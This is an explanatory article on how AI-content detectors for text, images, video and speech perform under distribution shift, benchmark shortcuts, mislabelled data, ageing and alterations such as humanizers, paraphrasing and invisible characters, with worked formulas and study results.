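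Hive based its 96.9% score on the video alone, but the score is easy to mistake for the probability that the event never happened, which made the error more persuasive. Hive couldn't take into account the other footage from the café, which was much better evidence. Even if it correctly flagged the video because of an AI filter, the flag had no bearing on whether Netanyahu was alive.

A false alarm can do lasting damage even after a correction. Early in the war between Israel and Hamas, some observers dismissed a picture of a charred body as an AI fake. Thompson writes that several experts said it was probably real, but by then the doubts had spread widely. Gazis and colleagues describe a broader harm, the "liar's dividend", in which public figures exploit the existence of deepfakes to deny authentic evidence against them. If a detector wrongly flags real footage as fake, they can cite it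 as an apparently neutral source.

The risk depends heavily on the tool. Suppose a photo editor receives 100 authentic war photos and ten whose meaning has been changed with AI, and the detectors perform as they did in NewsGuard's audit. ZeroGPT would catch about nine of the altered photos but also flag 20 authentic ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Sightengine would flag no authentic photos but miss about seven of the ten altered ones.

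## Why do good benchmark scores fail to carry over to new material?

A benchmark score estimates how often a detector errs on items like those in the benchmark. Call the distribution of those items *P*, and the distribution of the items a user will actually check *Q*. The user's error rate is

$$R_Q = (1-\pi_Q)\,\mathrm{FPR}_Q + \pi_Q\,\mathrm{FNR}_Q$$

where π is the share of AI-made items and FNR is the false negative rate. The benchmark estimates the same quantity for *P*. Adding more items from *P* makes the estimate more precise but gives no information about *Q*. Researchers call a difference between the two a distribution shift.

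The formula helps predict which error a shift will raise, because the FPR depends only on the human items and the FNR only on the AI items. For instance, a new chatbot can't make a detector flag more human essays unless the detector's maker lowers the threshold to catch the chatbot's text.

| What changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Generator | More AI items missed, no change in false positives |
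| Subject or genre | Either error, depending on which way scores move |
| Length | Either error, depending on the detector |
| Processing, such as compression | Either error, and sometimes both |
| Base rate | No change in either error rate, but more of the flags are wrong if AI items are rarer |
| Time | More AI items missed as generators change, and more false positives if people start to write like chatbots |

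### Scores that move past a fixed threshold

Suppose a detector's scores for human news articles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AI news articles average 4, with the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the human articles. The maker then sells the detector to people who check instruction manuals, whose repetitive wording raises every score by 1, and to people who check diaries, where every score is 1 lower.

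| | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 1.0% | 4.7% | 0.998 |
| Manuals | 9.2% | 0.4% | 0.998 |
| Diaries | 0.04% | 25% | 0.998 |

The detector's false positive rate on manuals is nine times what its maker promised, even though it ranks AI text above human text as well in manuals as in news. A threshold of 3.33 would bring the rate on manuals back to 1%.

A detector's best threshold can change with the material. In *READER* (2026), most existing text detectors were less accurate with one threshold for all kinds of text than with a separate threshold for each. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports that for most image detectors, the best threshold varied with the collection of real photos. Users can set their own threshold on human texts of the right kind, but they need more than the 391 that Ozaman had for Kazakh. With that many,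 a threshold set to flag 1% of human texts could actually flag anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%.

Text length can affect scores even when the genre stays the same. Many likelihood methods average a quantity over all the tokens in a text, and an average over fewer tokens varies more. If a text is a quarter as long, the standard deviation of its score roughly doubles. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) calculates that a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the human average would then be only 1.16 above it, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 12.2%. In the study's tests on real texts, Binoculars flagged 29% of 10-token human passages at a threshold set to flag 5% of 200-token ones.

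But plain log-likelihood, with its threshold set in the same way, flagged only 1% of the short passages. Its average score for human text also changes with length, probably because a model predicts words less accurately when it has seen little of the text, which makes short passages look more human. So short texts don't raise the FPR of every detector. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the FPR back to 5% on average, but even then none of the three detectors tested caught as much as 80% of AI text at any length up to 200 tokens.

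Changing a detector's threshold won't help if the detector can't rank AI text above human text in the new material. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, by Nakajima and Mizuno, tested four free detectors, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, on research abstracts that 23 language models had rewritten. The thresholds suited the material because the researchers had set them on human abstracts from the same journal, but the detectors still missed more than two-thirds of each model's rewrites. They also ranked rewrites above human abstracts only modestly more often than chance.

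An auditor can tell a bad threshold from bad ranking by testing a detector twice, first at its default threshold and then at one set on separate texts. If the second result is much better, the default threshold was the problem. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of posts about disasters, uses each detector's default threshold where it has one, and then a threshold set on 6,000 separate texts.

A detector's average score across genres can also hide poor performance on one of them. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on five kinds of Chinese text, some written by AI alone and some by AI and people together. The same kinds of text were hard for likelihood methods in every setting, but the hardest kind for trained classifiers varied by setting. A classifier's good result on legal text written by AI alone is therefore a poor guide to its performance on legal text that a person helped write.

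### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates human from AI items in one dataset but has nothing to do with whether a model made them. One example is a chatbot's opening remark, such as "Sure! Here's a title", left in a dataset's AI texts. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on such data was 99.9% accurate on normal test texts, but recognised only 12.1% of human texts as human after the researchers altered them to exploit the shortcut. Such a classifier could also miss AI text if a student deleted the chatbot's first line.

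In GenImage, a large benchmark with images from eight generators, a detector can use file format and image size to tell real images from AI images. The real images are web photos of many sizes, saved as JPEGs, which lose some detail. The AI images are PNGs, which keep all the detail, and all images from the same generator are the same size. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Fake or JPEG?* that detectors trained on GenImage were partly detecting JPEG compression.

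The detectors began to call AI images real once the images were compressed. Compression might have erased the generators' traces, so the test was repeated on uncompressed real photos, which have no such traces. A detector trained on pictures by the generator Midjourney recognised 80.5% of these photos as real, 94.8% after light compression, and all of them after heavy compression. This detector therefore treated compression itself as evidence that a photo was real.

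Image size also affected accuracy. BigGAN, another generator in the benchmark, makes images of 128 by 128 pixels. A detector trained on these images recognised most real photos but did worse on very small ones, with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors on real and AI images with the same compression and similar sizes. Average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, even though less than a quarter of the training images remained. But accuracy fell by about seven points when a detector trained on Stable Diffusion images was tested on Wukong images, which are the same size. Relying on image size had inflated scores on generators with matching sizes, even though relying on both size and compression had lowered average accuracy.

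### Thirty features and two datasets

To look for shortcuts in text detection, Pudasaini and colleagues used classifiers simple enough to inspect. They described each text with 38 numerical features, such as its paragraph count, its share of pronouns and how much the program gzip could compress it. For each of two public datasets, they kept the 30 most useful features and trained four common types of classifier. One dataset, PAN-CLEF 2025, contains essays, news and fiction. The other, COLING 2025, is much larger and more varied, and includes student essays, peer reviews and scientific papers.

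They measured performance mainly with F1, which combines precision and the TPR:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP}+\mathrm{FP}+\mathrm{FN}}$$

The best classifier on PAN-CLEF scored 0.9734, which would have placed second in that year's contest, and the best on COLING scored 0.8025. The table shows the results after the researchers swapped the datasets. TP, FP and FN are the numbers of AI texts caught, human texts flagged as AI and AI texts missed. The last row, which isn't from the study, gives the F1 of a program that calls every text AI, calculated from the number of human and AI texts in the tests.

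| | Trained and tested on PAN-CLEF | Trained on PAN-CLEF, tested on COLING | Trained and tested on COLING | Trained on COLING, tested on PAN-CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| XGBoost | 0.969 | 0.672 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Random forest | 0.958 | 0.749 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression | 0.955 | 0.765 | 0.755 | 0.828 |
| Calling every text AI | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.784 |

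All four classifiers trained on PAN-CLEF did much worse on COLING. Pudasaini and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifiers had learned peculiarities of one dataset, though they acknowledge that COLING may be harder. Difficulty could explain nearly the whole drop for two of the classifiers, because they did about as well on COLING as classifiers of the same type trained on it. XGBoost is a better example of failure to transfer, because it scored 11 points lower than the version trained on COLING.

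The last row shows a bigger problem. F1 doesn't count correctly recognised human texts, so a classifier that flags everything gets a fairly high F1 on a test with mostly AI texts. The random forest's 0.80 on COLING is barely higher. In one COLING test, it wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%). Its accuracy can't fall much on another dataset because it is already so low on its own. The PAN-CLEF classifiers were much better on their own dataset, where the support vector machine wrongly flagged 6% of human texts.

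The researchers also tested the best classifier from each dataset on text from three models that neither dataset included. The support vector machine trained on PAN-CLEF missed under 1% of the texts by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but 23% of those by GPT-5.2. The random forest trained on COLING missed about 3% of those by DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 but 18% of those by Gemini. Each classifier rarely missed texts by the model that the other missed most often. This test included no human texts, and a 3% miss rate is unimpressive for a detector that also flags three-quarters of human writing.

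Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, a method that measures how far each feature moved a verdict towards human or AI, to find out what the classifiers relied on. The most important feature for PAN-CLEF was the variety of word classes (nouns, verbs and so on). For COLING it was the paragraph count, followed by how well the text compressed. The human texts that the COLING classifier labelled correctly had a median of 17 paragraphs, while the AI texts it labelled correctly and the human texts it wrongly flagged each had a median of one. A human-written essay could therefore be flagged because it was pasted into a form that removes line breaks.

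The finding about paragraphs is good evidence of a shortcut, but the one about word classes is harder to interpret. The word-class feature is supposed to be an entropy, which can't exceed 5.6 bits with about 50 word classes. Its average is about 2.3 for PAN-CLEF texts but about 12 for COLING texts, so the researchers probably calculated it differently for the two datasets. If so, a classifier trained on PAN-CLEF received numbers on the wrong scale when tested on COLING, which may explain part of the drop.

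Another of their results suggests that the features carry over to some extent. On a third dataset, Ghostbuster, the support vector machine trained on PAN-CLEF had an average F1 of 0.64. When the researchers combined it with the other three classifiers, F1 rose to 0.95. If all four had learned only the peculiarities of PAN-CLEF, combining them shouldn't have worked so well.

### How much of a deepfake benchmark can a general model solve?

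Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, tested the benchmarks themselves. They started with general-purpose models that had learned from large amounts of unlabelled video, images or speech, without any training to detect deepfakes. Such a model turns each item into a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers froze the model, so that these numbers couldn't adapt to the task, and trained only a linear classifier on top:

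$$s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b$$

It learns one weight for each number, plus a constant, and can use only distinctions that the general model already makes. The table shows its results beside those of the best specialised detector in each comparison.

| | Linear classifier | Best specialised detector |
|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench, AI video (AUROC) | 0.885 | 0.898 |
| Celeb-DF++, manipulated faces (AUROC) | 0.797 | 0.830 |
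| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic speech (equal error rate) | 4.8% | 4.0% |

On video, the linear classifier beat eight of the ten best published detectors, although all the fakes in its training data came from a single generator. It also beat seven of eight detectors on faces and four of five on speech.

Pagon and colleagues conclude that a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a detector has learned anything about forgery. They recommend running this kind of linear classifier on every new benchmark and judging specialised detectors on the items that classifier gets wrong.

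The recommendation is sensible, but the scores somewhat overstate the linear classifier's performance. A general model has many layers, each of which produces a different list of numbers, and the researchers report the layer that did best on the test. Someone who had to choose a layer in advance could do much worse. On Celeb-DF++, the sixth layer scored 0.797 and the eleventh scored 0.483, which is slightly worse than chance.

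The conclusion also doesn't fully follow from the result. A general video model might well represent real evidence of generation, such as a hand that moves unnaturally, even though nobody designed it to. The linear classifier would then be using that evidence rather than a shortcut like JPEG compression, which has nothing to do with whether an image is AI-generated. UnivFD, one of the specialised detectors it was compared with, is itself a simple classifier built on a general-purpose model. Testing the linear classifier on fakes from social media could help decide between these explanations. If it relies on a shortcut, it should fail there, as free detectors did on Deepfake-Eval-2024, but if it uses real evidence, it should keep at least some of its accuracy.

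The same study offers a partial explanation of why some generators are harder to detect than others. For each generator *g* in a test, Pagon and colleagues measured how far its items lay from the real training items and from the nearest group of fake ones, then took the difference:

$$\Delta(g) = d_{\text{real}}(g) - d_{\text{fake}}(g)$$

Generators were usually easier to detect when their output resembled the fakes in the training data more than it resembled real items. The rank correlation between this relative similarity and ease of detection reached 0.94 for video, 0.73 for faces and 0.78 for speech. A benchmark with dozens of generators may therefore test little that is new if most of them resemble the ones in the training data.

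The linear classifier caught an average of 89% of English synthetic speech across 84 generators, but it caught all the speech from several generators and only 39% from DeepGram.

### Leakage and wrong labels

A public benchmark can end up in a detector's training data, either because a developer adds it or because an automatic web crawl collects it. The detector then scores well on the benchmark partly because it was trained on the answers.

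Developers can check whether benchmark clips also appear in a detector's training data. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) evaluated a detector made by their employer, BitMind. They compared frames from several face-video benchmarks with its training data and found near-copies of some clips. Including those clips changed the AUROC by at most 0.017, so the overlap had little effect in this case. The check couldn't rule out subtler overlap, such as different footage of the same celebrities.

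Wrong labels can distort scores even more. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) reports that in one prepared test set of DetectRL, a benchmark for text detectors, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled human were written by machines. A perfect detector would therefore appear to have a false positive rate of 33%. The matching training set had the same fault in 10,847 of 32,574 records, so a detector trained on it would learn from many wrong labels. The original collection did not have this error, which arose when someone divided it into sets.

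These may not be isolated cases. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) applied several quality checks to datasets of AI text from contests and scientific papers, and every dataset failed at least one. It concluded that none allowed a reliable estimate of a detector's performance. A dataset that fails one check can still be useful, but small differences between detectors' scores on it don't mean much.

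### Ageing

Even a clean benchmark goes out of date as generators change. Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute built a detector with an AUROC above 0.998 on current deepfakes (*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection*, 2025), but its true positive rate was over 30% lower on deepfakes made with techniques from six months later. In *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025), detectors trained on a series of older generators had an average AUROC of about 0.59 on the next one, where 0.5 is chance.

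Text detectors lose accuracy less evenly as new models come out. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on abstracts rewritten by a company's earlier models, then tested them on rewrites by its next model, with the threshold set to flag 1% of human abstracts. For 18 of 20 new models, the detectors caught more than 85% of the rewrites. But they caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, failures that a test on a typical new model would not have revealed.

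Detectors trained on newer models can also fail on text from older ones. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI models, all versions of GPT-5.6, caught at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. A detector could therefore fail an old benchmark while working well on current text, or the reverse.

How well a detector works on a new model depends more on the model's vocabulary than on its age. Nakajima and Mizuno compared word frequencies for each pair of models and found that the more these differed, the worse detection carried over from one model to the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most in vocabulary from their companies' earlier models. A detector trained on a version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the abstracts rewritten by Llama 3.3, a model from a different company but the same period. The study tested only rewritten abstracts, so vocabulary may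 matter less when models write from scratch.

### Why do some detectors carry over better?

Some commercial detectors do work on new material. Miyachi and Uys froze BitMind's detector in April 2026 and tested it on images and videos people generated more than two months later. It caught 92.3% of 16,068 images and 80.0% of 17,039 videos, with little change over the three weeks of the test. BitMind ran the test itself and included no real media, so the test didn't measure false alarms. Many of the items may also have come from generators the detector had already been trained on.

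The same company's results on public benchmarks show how much the choice of material still matters. (BitMind uses separate models for images and video.)

| | AUROC | Fakes caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 0.9999 | 99.9% |
| Community Forensics, images from 21 generators | 0.991 | 95.8% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, images | 0.915 | 58.0% |
| Deepfake-Eval-2024, video | 0.822 | 23.6% |

On Deepfake-Eval-2024, this is roughly as good as the best commercial detectors in the benchmark's original evaluation, which had AUROCs of 0.90 for images and 0.79 for video. So the better products keep some of their ability on material from social media, where the free detectors did little better than chance. But a platform that allows at most 1% false alarms would still miss three-quarters of the fake videos.

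Recent and varied training data is probably one reason for the better results. Miyachi and Uys tested three versions of BitMind's image detector on the same set of pictures from recent generators. The November 2025 version had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April version. Only the November score measures transfer to new generators, because the later versions had already trained on images from the generators in the test. Their higher scores show the benefit of updating the detector, although the versions may also have differed in design.

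Training a detector on many generators doesn't ensure that it will catch a new one. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector on rewrites by all 22 earlier models from three companies, and it still missed more than half of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. A large training set helps with a new generator only if something in it resembles that generator.

Combining different kinds of models also seems to help. BitMind's image detector averages the outputs of four networks. On a test with 31 kinds of fake images, each network had an AUROC below 0.85 on at least two kinds, and one scored 0.211 on a set of face swaps, far worse than chance. The combination stayed above 0.85 on all 31. This fits the result on Ghostbuster, where combining four text classifiers worked much better than using one. But on shrunken or heavily compressed face swaps, one of the four networks did better alone than the combination.

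Of the 21 generators in Community Forensics, Hourglass was by far the hardest for the detector, with an AUROC of 0.856. Most current image generators first create a compressed version of a picture and then decode it into pixels, but Hourglass works on the pixels directly. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector partly relies on traces of the decoding step, which Hourglass doesn't leave. They are cautious about this explanation because the detector also recognises some other generators without such a step.

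Outsiders can't tell whether most commercial detectors work on text from new generators or need an update first, as Pangram's did in May 2026. The difference matters in the weeks after a new model appears, though customers may not care as long as the updates keep coming. To measure it, an auditor would have to test a version of the detector that predates the generator, and include human texts to check that the detector isn't simply flagging more of everything.

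## How well do detectors hold up when someone alters the input?

A detector can miss text from a new chatbot simply because it differs from earlier AI text, though such differences can either raise or lower the detector's scores. Someone who wants AI text to pass as human can try several alterations and keep the one that evades detection.

Most robustness tests apply a fixed list of alterations and average the results. Suppose an AI text has *K* altered versions, *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, and the detector flags any score above the threshold τ. The usual test reports the first of these quantities, but the second is what counts against an adversary who can see the scores:

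$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(x_k) > \tau\big) \qquad\qquad P\Big(\min_k s(x_k) > \tau\Big)$$

The second can't be larger than the first, because the detector has to catch even the version with the lowest score.

In August 2025, Pangram published its detection rates for text from 20 humanizers and paraphrasing tools. The rates average 98.0%, but a student can pick the tool that works best. That was Undetectable AI, which got 9.7% of its text past Pangram, compared with an average of 2.0% across all 20 tools. If the student can also check each attempt and try again, and each attempt has an independent 9.7% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Rewrites of the same essay resemble each other, so the real chance is probably lower, though still well above 9.7%.

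In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg had language models rewrite research abstracts, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that an automated search had tuned to evade a particular detector. Pangram 3.3.2 caught 96.0% of the ordinary rewrites and 27.0% of the tuned ones. The researchers checked that the tuned rewrites generally kept the content of the originals. The same version of Pangram caught 75% of Epoch AI's imitations of scientific prose, which were written with an untuned prompt.

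Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the evader moving after the company. A published detector stays fixed until the company updates it, while the evader can respond to it immediately. An update may well defeat the tuned prompt, but the evader can then repeat the search.

An adversary may not need to alter the text if another model's output already passes as human. Ren and colleagues found that, shortly after GPT-5.4's release, Pangram labelled only 34% of the model's texts as AI or AI-assisted. They also cite an experiment in which Pangram detected 3% of the output of models fine-tuned on a single author's style.

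Adaptive tests can make a tool look worse than it is in ordinary use, since most people who submit AI text don't run an automated search for wording that evades detection. The journalist who got 86% of a hand-picked set past Pangram also found that small changes in word order could reverse its classification of short passages. He wrote in Indicator that he was still "relatively impressed".

### From one paraphraser to a list of alterations

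In 2023, Krishna and colleagues showed that automatic paraphrasing could defeat the detectors of the time. Their paraphraser, DIPPER, rewrites a passage without being tuned against any particular detector. As a defence, they proposed retrieval, in which a chatbot's provider stores its past output and searches it for a match. RAID, a large public benchmark released a year later, includes ready-made altered versions of its texts and made paraphrasing the standard stress test.

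Some of these results are now out of date. Newer trained classifiers generally get near-perfect scores on the older benchmarks, according to Ren and colleagues. Ordinary paraphrasing can make AI text easier to detect, because the paraphraser is a language model and leaves its own traces. Rewriting designed to evade detection still works, however. In a 2026 study by Ranganath and Ramesh, cited in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, a model trained to evade detectors cut the average share of AI text caught to 0.1%, at a 1% false positive rate (FPR).

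### Altering the human texts too

Nearly all of this work alters AI texts and compares them with unaltered human ones. But honest writers also alter their texts, for instance by correcting grammar, changing the formatting or copying from a web page that contains invisible characters. Shill and Nandi's *Attacking Only Half the Data* (October 2026) applied the same alterations to both AI and human texts.

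The study tested nine detectors on 1,440 human and 720 AI texts from each of two benchmarks, RAID and DetectRL. Seven of the detectors were likelihood methods, including Binoculars and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT. The other two were trained classifiers: RADAR, which its makers trained against a paraphraser, and a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's answers. RAID has eleven alterations and the study's version of DetectRL has seven, which makes 162 combinations of detector and alteration.

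Let *H* and *M* be a random human text and a random machine text, and *H*ₐ and *M*ₐ the same texts after alteration *a*. The two ways of measuring AUROC are

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_1(a) = P\big(s(M_a) > s(H)\big) \qquad \mathrm{AUROC}_2(a) = P\big(s(M_a) > s(H_a)\big)$$

The first is one-sided and the second is two-sided. An invented example shows how far they can differ. It has three human texts and three AI texts, and the alteration adds 4 to every score.

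| | Human scores | AI scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 0.89 |
| One-sided | 1, 2, 4 | 7, 9, 10 | 1.00 |
| Two-sided | 5, 6, 8 | 7, 9, 10 | 0.89 |

The detector ranks the altered texts in the same order as before, but a threshold of 4.5, which flagged none of the three human texts before the alteration, now flags all of them. On the one-sided measure, which doesn't count these false positives, the detector now scores perfectly.

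Shill and Nandi found the same pattern in real detectors. The one-sided AUROC rose in 39 of the 162 combinations, and 31 of those rises were statistically significant. The two-sided AUROC did not rise significantly in any combination, and it fell significantly in 93.

They also set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of unaltered human texts. The table shows the share of AI texts caught, then the share of human texts wrongly flagged, after some of the RAID alterations.

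| | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | Log-likelihood | RADAR | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% / 1% | 69% / 1% | 21% / 1% | 24% / 1% | 23% / 1% |
| Paraphrase | 68% / 14% | 59% / 20% | 6% / 0% | 21% / 3% | 19% / 7% |
| Synonyms | 30% / 0% | 22% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 16% / 1% | 17% / 1% |
| Look-alike letters | 16% / 0% | 8% / 1% | 11% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Invisible characters | 80% / 62% | 6% / 2% | 95% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
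| Extra spaces | 62% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 13% / 1% | 0% / 0% |

Invisible characters make plain log-likelihood, otherwise a poor detector, flag almost any text that contains them. It flags 95% of AI texts with the characters and 98% of human texts with them. Its AUROC is 0.996 when only the AI texts are altered (one-sided) but 0.576 when the human texts are altered too (two-sided). On DetectRL, it flagged all 1,440 altered human texts. The characters probably repeat in a regular pattern that a language model soon picks up, so any text full of them looks predictable.

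Paraphrasing raised the one-sided AUROC of Binoculars from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its true positive rate (TPR) at 1% FPR from 0.74 to 0.68. Both changes are significant. They can occur together because paraphrasing makes the AI texts' scores more alike. The lowest scores rise above most human scores, which improves the ranking, but some of the highest fall below the 1% FPR threshold. The two-sided AUROC after paraphrasing was 0.81, lower than on unaltered text.

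On RAID, all nine detectors caught fewer AI texts after paraphrasing, but on DetectRL, five of the nine caught more, including Binoculars, whose detection rate rose from 73% to 78%. So whether this kind of paraphrasing helps someone evade detection depends on the texts as well as the detector. False flags rose more consistently, since Binoculars also flagged 8% of paraphrased human texts on DetectRL.

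Shill and Nandi reran Fast-DetectGPT with Falcon-7B, the stronger language model that the detector's makers recommend. This version did better on unaltered text but flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters as AI-written, compared with 2% for the GPT-Neo version. They conclude that a stronger detector is more prone to false accusations. But the two language models also split unusual characters into tokens differently, which could explain the result regardless of their strength.

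### How much do altered human texts matter?

A false positive rate of 98% sounds alarming, but few honest essays are full of invisible characters. If a share *q* of human texts have gone through an alteration, the overall rate is

$$\mathrm{FPR} = (1-q)\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{unaltered}} + q\,\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{altered}}$$

For log-likelihood with invisible characters, *q* = 1% is enough to double the rate from 1% to about 2%. For Binoculars with paraphrasing, *q* = 10% raises it to 2.3%. If only cheats use the alteration, *q* is zero and the one-sided test is right. The two-sided test applies if everybody uses it. A university would need to know how many of its honest students use the alteration.

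For some alterations, *q* is certainly not small. Many people who write in a second language use machine translation. After DetectRL's texts were translated into another language and back, RADAR's two-sided AUROC was 0.554, hardly better than chance, and it flagged 37% of the translated human texts. Its one-sided AUROC rose from 0.921 to 0.956, which on its own suggests that translation helped. Professional editing is common too, but Park and colleagues found that it changed scores enough to matter in practice for only seven of their 13 detectors.

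Some of the flags counted as false in the paraphrase row are arguably correct, because a model chose much of the wording. Flags on human-written text with added invisible characters or extra spaces are errors, because these changes leave the author's words intact.

Shortening a text can hurt detection as much as altering it. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Binoculars held steady, while Fast-DetectGPT's TPR fell from 0.72 to 0.32 with no increase in false flags. RADAR's TPR rose from 0.24 to 0.74, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. RADAR was 24 times as likely to flag an AI-written text as a human one at full length, but only 1.2 times as likely at 50 words, so its flags on the short texts were almost worthless.

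A newer detector has the same weakness. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) reports false positive rates of 64% to 71% for two of three unfamiliar generators on documents under 500 characters (roughly 80 words), compared with 0.66% under standard conditions.

### What cleaning the input repairs

Alterations that change the characters but not the words are easy to undo. Shill and Nandi removed invisible characters, replaced look-alike letters with ordinary ones and reduced repeated spaces to one, then reran the detectors at the same thresholds.

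| | AI text caught, as a share of the unaltered rate |
|---|---|
| Invisible characters | 99–100% |
| Look-alike letters | 86–103% |
| Extra spaces | 90–100% |

Cleaning also nearly eliminated false flags. The Log-likelihood detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human texts with invisible characters before cleaning and 1.0% after. On the DetectRL benchmark, cleaning restored only 16% to 91% of detection after the look-alike alteration, because DetectRL's version of that alteration also swaps words.

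Cleaning the text with a list of 1,861 look-alike characters, instead of the researchers' own list of 47, changed 15% of the unaltered RAID texts and made four of the nine detectors falsely flag more ordinary human writing. Both benchmarks are in English. Replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would ruin a Russian essay, so a detector would have to identify the language before cleaning the text.

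Published results on these alterations therefore mostly measure whether someone cleaned the text before running the detector. Commercial products may already clean it (GPTZero's makers describe such a step), and if they do, the bottom rows of the larger table don't apply to them.

Cleaning can't undo paraphrasing or synonym substitution, because the altered text doesn't show what the original words were. Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every document before scoring it, on the theory that an evader can't control what a paraphraser will produce. This lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81 on otherwise unaltered text, because the paraphraser had removed the traces that the detector needed.

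### Why the two families fail differently

Synonyms hurt likelihood methods most, because they replace the probable words these methods rely on with rarer ones. In the earlier example, "The dog chased the ball" had a perplexity of 6.3. If "pursued", with a probability of 0.01, replaces "chased", with 0.10, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 10. This changes one word in five, close to the median of 21% changed by the synonym alteration on RAID. On Binoculars, the scores of human texts moved in the same direction but less than half as far, since people already choose improbable words.

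Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT correct for unusual topics, but the correction doesn't help when someone replaces words with synonyms, because that changes the gap the detectors measure between the actual words and those a language model predicts.

Trained classifiers rely on patterns that mostly survive when a few words change. Replacing words with synonyms lowered AUROC by only 0.01 for RADAR and 0.03 for RoBERTa. At a strict threshold, however, RADAR's true positive rate fell by a third, from 0.24 to 0.16, so Shill and Nandi's description of the two detectors as almost unaffected overstates their robustness there.

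Strange characters do far more harm to classifiers. They break familiar words into fragments that rarely occur in the training examples, and both classifiers detected none of the altered AI texts. RADAR's AUROC does not reflect this failure. Under invisible characters, its one-sided AUROC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 while its TPR fell to zero, because almost every altered AI text scored above most human texts but below the threshold.

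Two classifiers from 2023 are weak evidence for a rule about the whole family, and a test of commercial products suggests the opposite. The University of Florida's *Watching the detectors* (2026) describes a study by Patrick Traynor and colleagues, who took about 6,000 papers submitted to computer security conferences before ChatGPT and had language models write counterparts. Five popular commercial detectors had false positive rates from 0.05% to 68.6% and false negative rates from 0.3% to 99.6%. Two of them did well at first, but their reliability fell sharply when the researchers asked the models for more complex vocabulary. The university's account doesn't name the tools or give the size of the drop.

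Most commercial detectors are now trained classifiers. If those two products are too, then changing the vocabulary can also defeat trained classifiers. The results are compatible if it matters how the vocabulary is changed. Replacing words one at a time leaves the sentence structure intact, while a model that writes in a different register from the start may also change its phrasing and rhythm.

### Humanizers against commercial detectors

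Even tests of the same humanizer seem to contradict each other. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyses a public leaderboard that tested 11 humanizers in October 2026 by running 33 AI texts through them and scoring the results with seven commercial detectors. Undetectable AI came last at evasion, with an average score of 0.13 on a scale where 1 means certainly human. In the Notre Dame study, the same humanizer got at least 96% of AI abstracts past both Pangram and GPTZero.

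The table sets these results beside others for Undetectable AI and for StealthGPT, another humanizer that several tests included.

| | Undetectable AI | StealthGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram's test of its own detector, August 2025 | 90% caught | 96% caught |
| Comparison of four detectors, 2025 | not tested | Pangram caught 95–100%, GPTZero 23–74% |
| Karr and colleagues, Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, 2026 | 1.5–4% caught | not tested |
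| Wang and colleagues, seven detectors, October 2026 | average AI score of 0.87 | average AI score of 0.40 |

Detectors caught most text humanized by Undetectable AI, then almost none, then most again. The most likely reason is that both the humanizer and the detectors were updated. Karr and colleagues used version 11 of the humanizer and Pangram 3.2, and Pangram released versions 3.3 and 4 between that test and the leaderboard's October round. Pangram 3.2 gave humanized versions of recent abstracts an average AI score of only 0.03 to 0.04. If Pangram and GPTZero were both among the seven detectors and both still scored so low, the average human score would be at least 0.27, double the actual 0.13.

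The texts also differed, since Notre Dame used research abstracts, which the humanizer rewrote on a "Doctorate" setting, while the leaderboard uses essays, blog posts, emails and news. Running Notre Dame's humanized abstracts through the current detectors would show how much of the change is due to the detectors.

The figures for StealthGPT don't necessarily conflict. An average AI score of 0.40 across the seven detectors could mean that three recognised nearly all of the AI text and four recognised almost none, and Pangram could be one of the three.

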